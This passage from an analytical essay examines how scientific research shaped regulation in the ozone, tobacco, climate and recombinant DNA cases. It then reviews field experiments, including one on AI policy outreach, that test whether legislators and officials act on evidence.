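After heavy press coverage, American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and public health, without having to prove that damage had occurred. In March 1978 the EPA used a separate law on toxic substances to ban CFCs from non-essential sprays, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

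The ban cost little. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) points out that companies already sold roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and spray cans that used butane. The ban also did not cover refrigeration and air conditioning, where CFCs were harder to replace.

European governments had the same research but mostly adopted voluntary codes. The European public was less interested, and CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency. In his testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), recalls that company executives often served on official European delegations. His team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

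American policy then stalled too. President Reagan's first officials were sceptical of new restrictions, and in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew now. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. Bans abroad would have protected Americans and cost them almost nothing more.

### Three explanations of the Montreal Protocol

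In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The United States had proposed a 95% cut and the European Community a freeze. Poorer countries were given ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them do so. Trade sanctions discouraged countries from staying outside the agreement.

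The negotiators did not treat the Antarctic ozone hole as proof, though it looks like an obvious cause of the treaty. Benedick testified that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Parson (2003) likewise writes in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* that scientists did not resolve the question of the hole until the year after the treaty. If the hole helped bring about the treaty, it did so by alarming people about a danger scientists had predicted on other grounds.

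Parson attributes much of the agreement to authoritative scientific assessments, in which a large official group of scientists jointly states what the evidence shows. He argues that an assessment could change what governments did when the same claims had not, however well known and well verified they were. In 1986, an American-led assessment involving about 150 scientists concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Serious negotiations began that December.

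The timing supports Parson, since the theory was already twelve years old by 1986. Grundmann objects that the most important report on long-term ozone loss, by the Ozone Trends Panel, came out in 1988, after the treaty. That counts against crediting the 1988 report for Montreal, but does not affect the case for the 1986 assessment. A bigger problem for Parson is that European governments still wanted to wait, even though the European Commission had helped sponsor the 1986 assessment.

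Sunstein treats national self-interest as the main explanation. In 1987 the EPA wanted strong controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, but Reagan's budget office resisted them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by the industry's estimate. This is a good example of instrumental use, because the finding reached officials during the dispute and helped settle it.

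The EPA estimated, in 1985 dollars, that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits would be $1,373 billion if it made the cuts alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone fifty times over, the benefit would still have exceeded the cost. The United States gained from making the cuts whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

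These figures explain the American position much better than the British one. Britain's population was at least as vulnerable to skin cancer, so cuts would probably have been worth their cost there too, but its government followed Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Sunstein suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits, but it seems more likely that a few companies' losses counted for more than gains spread over a whole population. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on related work, objects more generally that national totals are a poor guide to what governments will do.

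The third explanation is that DuPont stood to profit from international limits on CFCs, which it began to support in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that a treaty offered a few producers the chance of new and more profitable markets. A limit on supply can also raise profits directly. If producers sell 100 units at $6 each, and each unit costs $5 to make, their profit is $100. If a treaty then halves output and the price rises to $9, their profit doubles to $200. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont's executives came to see that scarcity would raise prices and push customers towards the company's alternatives.

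DuPont also resented the advantage that the American ban had given European producers. It wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that production would not simply move abroad. These interests explain well why the largest American producer stopped opposing controls, but not why anyone wanted to restrict CFCs in the first place, because DuPont was adapting to a scientific theory and a ban that it had fought.

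DuPont had not accepted the scientific case for large cuts either. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

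DuPont's markets and technology cannot have changed much in those twenty days, but the evidence had changed. The company had also promised in 1975 to stop production if CFCs proved a threat to health, so the new findings were awkward to ignore. This is probably the best evidence that research directly changed a company's behaviour, but it is not conclusive. The report also made stricter rules and lawsuits more likely, and DuPont might have been looking for a good moment to leave a declining business.

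*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol itself increased research on alternatives to CFCs, although historians often say the treaty was easy because substitutes were ready. DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. An earlier version of Dugoua's paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group.

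Both accounts can be true, because a company can know of a promising molecule long before it knows how to produce it cheaply and safely. If most of the work came after 1987, the treaty itself produced part of the low cost that made it attractive. Governments that wait for a cheap substitute before they regulate may wait much longer than necessary.

### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies of smoking among hospital patients. Doll and Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar men who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Such a comparison cannot rule out that some unknown trait causes both smoking and cancer, but larger studies soon tracked healthy smokers and non-smokers over several years and found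 the same pattern.

The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved a link between smoking and cancer, promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced a research committee they would fund. The committee supported real scientists, but much of their work concerned other causes of cancer.

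Historians use the term *manufactured doubt* for the deliberate effort to keep a scientific question looking open after the evidence has largely settled it. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies could delay restrictions, and keep selling cigarettes in the meantime, without convincing anyone that cigarettes were safe. If a legislator would vote for restrictions only when 90% sure of the harm, it was enough to keep that legislator at 80%. The companies did this by calling for more research, which sounded responsible.

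Industries find it harder to cast doubt on research when a trusted body has reviewed all the evidence. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, appointed ten experts to review the evidence on smoking, after letting the tobacco industry and other groups object to any name. Their report of January 1964 drew on some 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Most of the evidence was years old, but the experts' review gave it an authority that individual studies had lacked, as the ozone assessment of 1986 later did for ozone research. The companies also could not easily attack a panel they had been allowed to vet.

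The Federal Trade Commission moved within weeks to require strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced the commission's rule with a law that required only a mild caution on packets. For several years, the law also barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. When a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, it is called *preemption*. Companies later cited the caution in court as evidence that smokers had known the risk. The first binding rule came fifteen years after the first strong studies and partly helped the industry.

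Research affected smokers more than the 1965 law suggests. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than one in eight do now. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces contributed to the decline, but many people quit because they learned that cigarettes could kill them. They didn't have to wait for government agencies, which can take decades to act on a finding.

### What Exxon knew and what lobbying cost

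Individuals can do much less to protect themselves from climate change. Scientists described the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the nineteenth century, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The largest oil companies employed scientists who understood this.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific articles by company researchers for every projection that gave both future temperatures and the greenhouse gases behind them, and found 16, in 12 documents written between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from other researchers.

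Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming later observed, and called it accurate if the gap was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. When they counted each graph or table once, instead of each scenario in it, ten of 12 (83%) were accurate. After they corrected for emissions that differed from the forecast, 75% were accurate by either count. On average the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers.

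A second measure, the skill score, compares a forecast's errors with the errors from predicting no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than predicting no warming scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The company's public statements were different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet support "reasonable predictions" about the climate, and his successor was still stressing uncertainty in 2013. Two of the researchers have supported campaigns for divestment from such companies and given expert help in lawsuits against them. But the documents are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

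The study establishes what Exxon knew, but not how much its silence mattered. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, and governments could read equally good forecasts by other scientists. If Exxon had published every memorandum in 1982, officials would have learned little new about the climate, but they would have learned that the industry agreed with those scientists. That might have mattered more, though nobody can say how much more, because legislators could no longer have cited the industry's doubts.

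Expected costs were also an obstacle to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Sunstein writes that prominent analyses put the costs to the United States far above the benefits. Other economists dispute those estimates, but American politicians of both parties believed the treaty was a bad bargain, and the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against such terms. China and India, whose emissions were growing fast, had accepted no limits.

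The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation cost society 60bn study finds* reports that the bill attracted about 14% of all recorded lobbying expenditure at the time, more than any other policy between 2000 and 2016.

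The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode first worked out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. People could bet on the bill in an online prediction market, and the price of a bet implied its odds of passing. As emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains, Meng and Rode checked whether a company's shares rose or fell when those odds improved. They then related the expected gains and losses to lobbying spending, and used a game-theoretic model to estimate how that spending affected the bill's chances.

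Firms expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill, including General Electric, spent slightly more on lobbying than those expected to lose, but had less influence. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* estimates that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued that 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies they valued the bill itself at about $460 billion.

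Even on these figures, lobbying probably did not decide the outcome. It raised the chance of failure from 45% to 58%, so the chance that the bill failed *because of* lobbying was 13/58, or about 22%, assuming that lobbying never saved the bill when it would otherwise have failed. The estimate also assumes that investors understood the bill and that the model correctly describes how companies compete for influence. Meng and Rode told Carbon Brief that their data could not show why the companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively (reposted by Skeptical Science as *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

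The result suggests that turning a company likely to lose from a bill into a winner helps the bill more than encouraging companies that already support it. Meng and Rode propose doing this by giving free permits to carefully chosen firms. In the ozone case, the prospect of selling substitutes similarly gave DuPont a way to gain from regulation.

### Genetic engineering and the scientists' moratorium

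In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared they might make ordinary bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied.

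In February 1975 the group and other researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They proposed extending the pause for the riskiest work and requiring physical safeguards in the laboratory for the rest, according to its risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines based on their proposals.

Aidinoff and Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology, think self-policing by scientists was only a small part of how genetic engineering came to be regulated, though people often cite the Asilomar conference as proof that scientists can govern dangerous research themselves. On the day the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened to ban the work entirely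 if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went further than the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other university towns held similar debates.

By pausing, the researchers risked losing priority for discoveries. But they expected to resume, and by adopting strict rules themselves they reduced the risk that Congress would impose worse ones. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, started only in 1976, so investors had almost nothing to lose when Berg wrote his letter. The NIH guidelines never bound private companies, although they did bind the researchers the early companies depended on.

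The feared accidents did not occur, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Companies considering a move there knew what the city would allow, and that certainty may have been worth more than the inspections cost.

### Comparing the delays

The table compares the four cases using the first American rule in each, because mixing countries would make the delays hard to compare.

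| | Ozone | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strong finding | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1950, hospital studies | 1979, National Academy panel | 1974, letter on possible risks |
| First binding rule | 1978, ban on most CFC sprays | 1965, law on packet warnings | 2010, greenhouse gas limits for cars | 1976, guidelines for NIH-funded work |
| Lag | 4 years | 15 years | 31 years | 2 years |
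| Cost to the industry | Low for sprays; $21 billion for the 1987 cuts | Low for the warning; very high if people stopped smoking | Very high for deep cuts | Almost none; researchers lost time |
| Substitutes | Ready for sprays, developed later for other uses | None as profitable to the companies | Expensive for most uses until recently | Safer laboratories and weakened bacteria |
| Concentration of producers | Five firms dominated world output | Six large American firms | Many firms and state companies | A small number of laboratories |
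| Visibility of harm | Skin cancer, and later the ozone hole | Common deaths, decades after starting to smoke | Gradual and spread across the world | No known victims |
| Need for other countries to act | High in the long run, though acting alone still paid | None | High | Low for most accidents |

Delays were generally longer where serious regulation, not just the first rule, was expected to cost more. The visibility of the harm does not explain this pattern. Lung cancer killed thousands of identifiable people every year while the harm from recombinant DNA was hypothetical, but the government acted much faster on recombinant DNA. International rivalry cannot explain the delay on cigarettes either, because the United States could regulate them at home without any other country's permission.

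Concentration in an industry seems able to either help or hinder regulation. Negotiators could deal with five CFC producers, and the politics changed when one large producer broke with the others. Six tobacco companies could just as easily meet in a hotel and agree on a common campaign. A small number of firms can agree on a policy quickly, and which policy they choose depends on whether any of them sees a profitable way to give up the product.

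These lags depend on the dates chosen. The climate lag is 114 years if counted from 1896, when an early paper described the risk, but about fifteen if counted from the broad scientific consensus of the 1990s. For ozone, the first strong finding could be dated to 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported measured losses. By that standard, the spray-can ban came ten years before the evidence. The first rules also differ greatly in force, since a warning on a cigarette packet is much weaker than a ban. An international agreement took thirteen years for ozone and eighteen for climate, and the climate agreement cut emissions far less.

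### Whether research changed the interests

A sceptic could say that research shapes policy only when powerful interests already agree with it. On this view, the United States restricted CFCs because it gained by doing so, and merely used the science to explain the decision.

For ozone, the order of events counts against this. In 1973 no important group favoured restricting CFCs, and a large industry had an interest in opposing it. By 1978 consumers, Congress and the EPA wanted limits, and by 1987 so did the largest producer. These positions changed as people learned more about the chemicals. In Sunstein's figures, more than a trillion dollars of the American benefits come from avoiding illnesses that scientists predicted, so his explanation depends on research as much as Parson's does.

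Research changed DuPont's interests indirectly. Molina and Rowland's warning alarmed consumers, whose reaction encouraged an American ban. The ban put American producers at a disadvantage abroad, which gave them a reason to want the same rules for everyone, and it gave them a head start on alternatives. Without the original warning, DuPont would have had no interest in such rules. The warning had no such effect in Britain for over a decade because no ban had changed the commercial position of Imperial Chemical Industries. The company came to support regulation after 1987, when it too saw a market for substitutes.

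Molina and Rowland were probably less essential than the research as a whole. Two other scientists had worked out the chlorine chain reaction in 1973, and James Lovelock had already measured CFCs in the air. Somebody would probably have connected the two findings within a few years, and the hole over Antarctica would have revealed the danger by 1985 at the latest. Their early warning still mattered, because some CFCs last a century and every year of growing production adds to the damage.

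The sceptic's claim is stronger for tobacco and fossil fuels. Research gave governments and the public strong reasons to want fewer cigarettes and lower emissions, but it did not give the companies a better business to move into. They remained opposed, and for a long time they secured weak rules or none. So the original claim is too strong, but these cases fit the narrower claim that research that harms an industry tends to produce binding rules slowly unless some companies can profit from the change or the public can act without the companies.

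Four cases are too few to establish even that. The table lists five characteristics that might explain the delays, besides politics and luck, so several explanations will fit all four delays. A fifth case could easily change the order.

These four cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because the conflict was dramatic and, in three of them, because the scientists turned out to be right. The sample leaves out chemicals that companies quietly withdrew and real dangers that no government ever addressed. Hindsight also affects the dates, because one can identify a "first strong finding" only after learning which findings held up. Many alarming papers appeared in 1974, and an official could not have known then that the one on CFCs would lead to a Nobel Prize.

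For chemicals, researchers could run a fairer test by taking every substance that an official scientific body warned about in, say, 1974, and recording over thirty years which warnings proved correct, which substances governments restricted, and how much their manufacturers stood to lose.

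## Experiments on whether officials act on research

Experiments come closer than histories of ozone and tobacco to showing what officials would have done without the research. In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly assign people in their normal work to different treatments, for example by briefing some legislators on a bill but not others. Because the groups differ only by chance, the legislators who weren't briefed show roughly what the briefed ones would have done without the briefing. This gives an estimate of p₀, the probability of a decision without the research, but only as an average over many decisions, most of them small.

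Many of these experiments measure only steps that come before a decision, such as whether an official clicks on a link. Clicks are weak evidence about votes, because an official may read about a danger without believing in it, or believe in it and do nothing.

### Getting legislators' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what attracts legislators to AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

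Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. The experiment did not measure votes, bills or opinions.

Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate. If 10% of control offices engaged, expert information would raise the rate to 12.8%; if 2% did, the rate would rise to less than 2.6%. The control email had less to click on, which may explain part of the increase.

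Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, according to Schiff and Schiff's summary. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that legislators are short of time and help. Emails about economic and technological competition did no better than emails about ethics, so an appeal to rivalry with China had no special advantage, at least at this early stage. But the emails went out while American AI policy still seemed bipartisan, before the polarisation that *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes.

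Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. The messages might still have seemed successful to someone who looked only at how many people opened them.

### Changing officials' minds

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed American state and local policymakers about three policy debates and showed them established expert findings, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. He compared officials who had seen a finding with those who had not, and also looked at how individual officials' answers changed. By both methods, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

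*Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, by Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, found Lee's study almost perfectly replicable, so calculation errors are unlikely. A bigger worry is that officials who distrust experts may have been less willing to answer, even though Lee invited a random sample from a nearly complete list of officials.

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) reports a contrasting result from an experiment with 954 Danish politicians. Their existing attitudes affected how they interpreted the information they were given, and more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. The results may differ because Lee told officials what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the information themselves. If so, this helps explain why official assessments mattered so much for ozone and tobacco, since a joint conclusion leaves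 readers less to interpret.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured how far officials change their minds. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Each official could then see the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36.

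After seeing a result, officials revised their predictions about a third of the way towards it. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones and did not tend to dismiss unwelcome findings. About a quarter did not change their estimate. However, the exercise took minutes and only required officials to revise a number on a tablet, not to spend public money.

### Signing a bill

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran an experiment closer to real decisions. He worked as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' issues in an unnamed state legislature. He approached 76 of the chamber's 99 members, and all 76 agreed to meet him. He briefed each on four bills drawn at random from sixteen, covering the problem each bill addressed, its cost and the legal changes it would make. He told legislators that the group had not endorsed any of the bills.

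He then counted cosponsorships, in which legislators publicly add their names to a bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. That is a relative increase of more than 60%, but in absolute terms it is about one extra cosponsorship for every nineteen briefings.

The briefings mostly convinced legislators who were already inclined to support such bills, so Zelizer concluded that better information had polarised the chamber. Hall and Deardorff's theory and the cheap-talk model both predict this result. Signing a bill takes little effort, so the experiment cannot show whether these legislators also worked harder on the bills. Evidence that they did would have favoured Hall and Deardorff's theory over the cheap-talk model.

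Information also spread between legislators. In a follow-up, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed legislator had nearly 80% of the effect of being briefed. In a third experiment, a group of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills together. Support for those bills rose most among members outside the sponsor's party, so discussion seems to have reduced partisanship, whereas private briefings had increased polarisation.

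*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley et al., 2021) describes an experiment that matched researchers on child and family policy with randomly chosen offices in the US Congress. Those offices later reported valuing research more than the control offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. Bills are closer to lawmaking than survey answers are, but legislators may add research to a bill they were going to introduce anyway, which would be symbolic use.

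### Changing what a government does

The second experiment by Hjort and colleagues tested whether telling mayors about a research finding changed policy. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had found that such letters get more people to pay on time. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked the municipalities whether they sent reminders.

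In the control group, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then scaling up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. They did not compare attendees with non-attendees because the mayors who came may have been keener to begin with.

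Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so every 100 invitations led to roughly four more municipalities adopting the policy. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 21 percentage points. No group received the same recommendation without the research behind it, so mayors may have responded to the suggestion itself.

Still, the session's content seems to have mattered. More than a year later, mayors who had attended, and even their tax officials, had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect. The session also did not increase the use of financial rewards for paying on time, which it might have done if it had only made mayors think harder about unpaid taxes.

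Governments sometimes fail to act even on their own results. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tries to influence people's behaviour through small changes to things such as letters and messages. The cities had chosen the question, helped to produce the evidence and could have used it easily, but they adopted a tested version after only 27% of the trials (about 20).

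Whether a version worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30% of the versions with a positive and statistically significant result, and 25% of those that appeared to do harm. They adopted 38% of the versions with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but there were so few trials that this gap could be due to chance.

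The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a message it already sent. A city that rewords an existing letter will keep sending it, but someone has to arrange to send a new letter each year. New messages might also have cost more, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they favored inertia as the explanation. Both researchers and practitioners had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

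This part of the study suggests that officials may fail to act on research even when no industry opposes it. The evidence is observational, because cities were not randomly assigned good results or a suitable existing letter. If AI policy works the same way, a safety test that an existing regulator can add to its routine is more likely to be adopted than one that needs a new agency.

### What donors can get

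Kalla and Broockman (2016) also tested the influence of money, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with a political organisation that wanted meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior people, such as members of Congress and their chiefs of staff, made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that donors were coming.

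That figure is not directly comparable with the 28% gain from expert information about AI, although it is far larger. It measures meetings, which can take an hour of a senior person's day, while the 28% measures clicks, which take a second. The offices and organisations were also different. Kalla and Broockman did not test whether the meetings changed any votes, but their result shows that a donation can help people get a meeting even when their arguments are no better than anyone else's. This matters for AI because companies and investors with a stake in the rules now spend heavily on American campaigns.

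### Why the results may not carry over

Research on AI risk often asks a government to impose losses on someone who can fight back. The experiments mostly did not.

| Experiment | Officials | Outcome | Effect | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | 7,300+ state legislative offices | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | +28% for expert information, +34% for stories | Nobody |
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | From 8.1% to 13.5% | The state budget, slightly |
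| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 mayors | Use of reminder letters | +10.3 points for those who attended | People who pay their taxes late |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | 30 cities, 73 trials | Adoption of tested messages | 27% adopted | Nobody, apart from the work involved |
| Kalla and Broockman | 191 congressional offices | Meetings with senior people | Three to four times as many | Others who wanted the time |

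The mayors had an incentive to act on the research about reminder letters, because they had told Hjort and colleagues that they wanted more tax revenue and the research showed a cheap way to raise it. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly because it was inexpensive and not obviously controversial, and they warn that other policies may be harder to change. By contrast, officials would have to give up revenue to act on a finding that a popular AI product is unsafe.

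Veterans' bills also faced little opposition. The legislature had 579 registered lobbyists representing 737 groups, none of them for veterans. Several of the bills still failed, typically because of cost. One would have let student officers keep a public scholarship for longer, and Zelizer thinks its cost of a little over $200,000 a year was probably enough to stop it. If so small a cost can defeat a bill with little opposition, an extra signature on such a bill is weak evidence of how legislators would treat a rule that would cost companies billions.

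One of the sixteen bills did meet organised opposition. A serious drafting error by its sponsor had alarmed powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefings pointed out the error. Legislators who heard about it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the others, 93% of whom supported it. Because the briefing and the lobbyists both gave legislators reason to oppose the bill, this result doesn't show research prevailing over an interest group.

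The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so legislators were apparently reacting to a problem that no longer existed. This result may be a fluke, since it comes from only one bill and a few dozen legislators, but it is a reason for researchers to update a warning when the facts change.

Few of these experiments involve contested policies, partly because researchers avoid them deliberately. An experiment on real legislation could change a law that affects people who never agreed to take part, so Zelizer kept to bipartisan issues with broad support. This precaution is sensible, but researchers who take it learn less about the conflicts where opposition to acting on research is strongest.

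Opponents also have little reason to respond to a small experiment. If every legislator in a country received a convincing briefing against a product, its makers would probably commission their own studies and lobby the same legislators, as the tobacco companies did. The effect of a briefing on 76 legislators may therefore overstate what a national campaign could achieve.

The experiments may also understate the influence of research. Zelizer's treatment was a single conversation with an intern, and respected scientists who came back every month might have more influence. A trial lasting a year or two also cannot detect conceptual use. Hjort and colleagues note that their design leaves out slower routes, such as gradual changes in how people think or pressure from citizens who have learned about a finding. A trial that presented the ozone warning to officials in 1974 and ended in 1976 would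 have missed almost all of the warning's effects.

### An experiment with an opponent in it

To learn whether research can overcome an incentive, an experiment would have to vary both. Suppose researchers randomly divide legislators into four groups before a vote on an AI safety bill. One group receives evidence of the danger, one receives a visit from companies that oppose the bill, one receives both, and one receives neither. The invented figures below show the share of each group that then supports the bill.

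| | No company visit | Company visit |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 30% | 20% |
| Evidence | 40% | 22% |

In this example, the evidence adds ten points when nobody objects but only two when the companies do. If the last figure were 30%, the visits would still lower support for the bill by ten points, but the evidence would add ten points whether or not the companies objected. Telling these cases apart requires testing evidence and money together. Most of the experiments above tested only evidence, and Kalla and Broockman tested only money.

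Such an experiment would need about 960 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point gap between those two effects at the usual significance level. That is about 3,800 legislators in total, more than half the number of offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed. Zelizer's method of using many bills would reduce the number of legislators needed, since 240 legislators considering sixteen bills each would make about as many decisions, but it would require sixteen bills that companies cared enough to oppose.

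Researchers would also need a way to vary the pressure without doing harm. They could not ethically arrange for a company to threaten legislators. A trade association with too few lobbyists to visit every office might agree to choose offices at random, though it would have little reason to let anyone publish the results. Researchers could more easily use a survey to tell some officials, truthfully, that particular companies oppose a bill, but a sentence in a survey would put much less pressure on them than the prospect of a well-funded opponent at the next election.

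Researchers could test the geopolitical incentive by varying what they tell officials about a rival state. In the assurance game described earlier, evidence of danger should make officials favour restraint only if they also expect the rival to hold back. Schiff and Schiff's design is partly similar, because it combined different kinds of message with an emphasis on either competition or ethics. But the emails about competition gave legislators another reason to take an interest in AI rather than a reason to reject a warning.

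A more recent experiment used policies on which people strongly disagree, including rent control, cash assistance, "stand your ground" self-defence laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an online survey of 232 elected local officials in the United States. Each official saw evidence on two of the policies, randomly assigned to be either strong (several studies with large samples) or weak (one small study or an anecdote).

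Strong evidence raised officials' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology still mattered sometimes, since conservatives found even the strong evidence for cash assistance less persuasive. Strong evidence for rent control raised support by more than one point, even though most economists think rent control does more harm than good. An interest group that can pay for good studies and choose which ones to show officials could presumably raise their support in the same way.

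Bergan and his colleagues varied the quality of the evidence but not the pressure on officials to disregard it. They acknowledge that partisan pressure may be stronger on prominent issues such as vaccines. The officials answered an online survey, in which no landlords' association or police union argued the other side, and they did not have to defend their answers to voters.

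## What citations and public comments show about the use of research

The experiments on officials tested a few policies at a time, mostly uncontested ones. Citation counts cover millions of documents, including some on policies that companies opposed. A *policy citation* is a reference to a scholarly work in a document written by or for policymakers. Counting them shows which research the writers chose to name.

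### How Overton counts citations

Most recent studies rely on Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019 of policy documents from governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and other groups. Its software scans each document for text that looks like a reference, picks out details such as the title and year, and looks for a match in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers assign to articles. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, note that the matching misses some real references to avoid false ones.

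Few papers are cited in policy documents. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked about 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against the policy documents Overton held in June 2020. They found that 3.9% had been cited at least once. The rate was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science.

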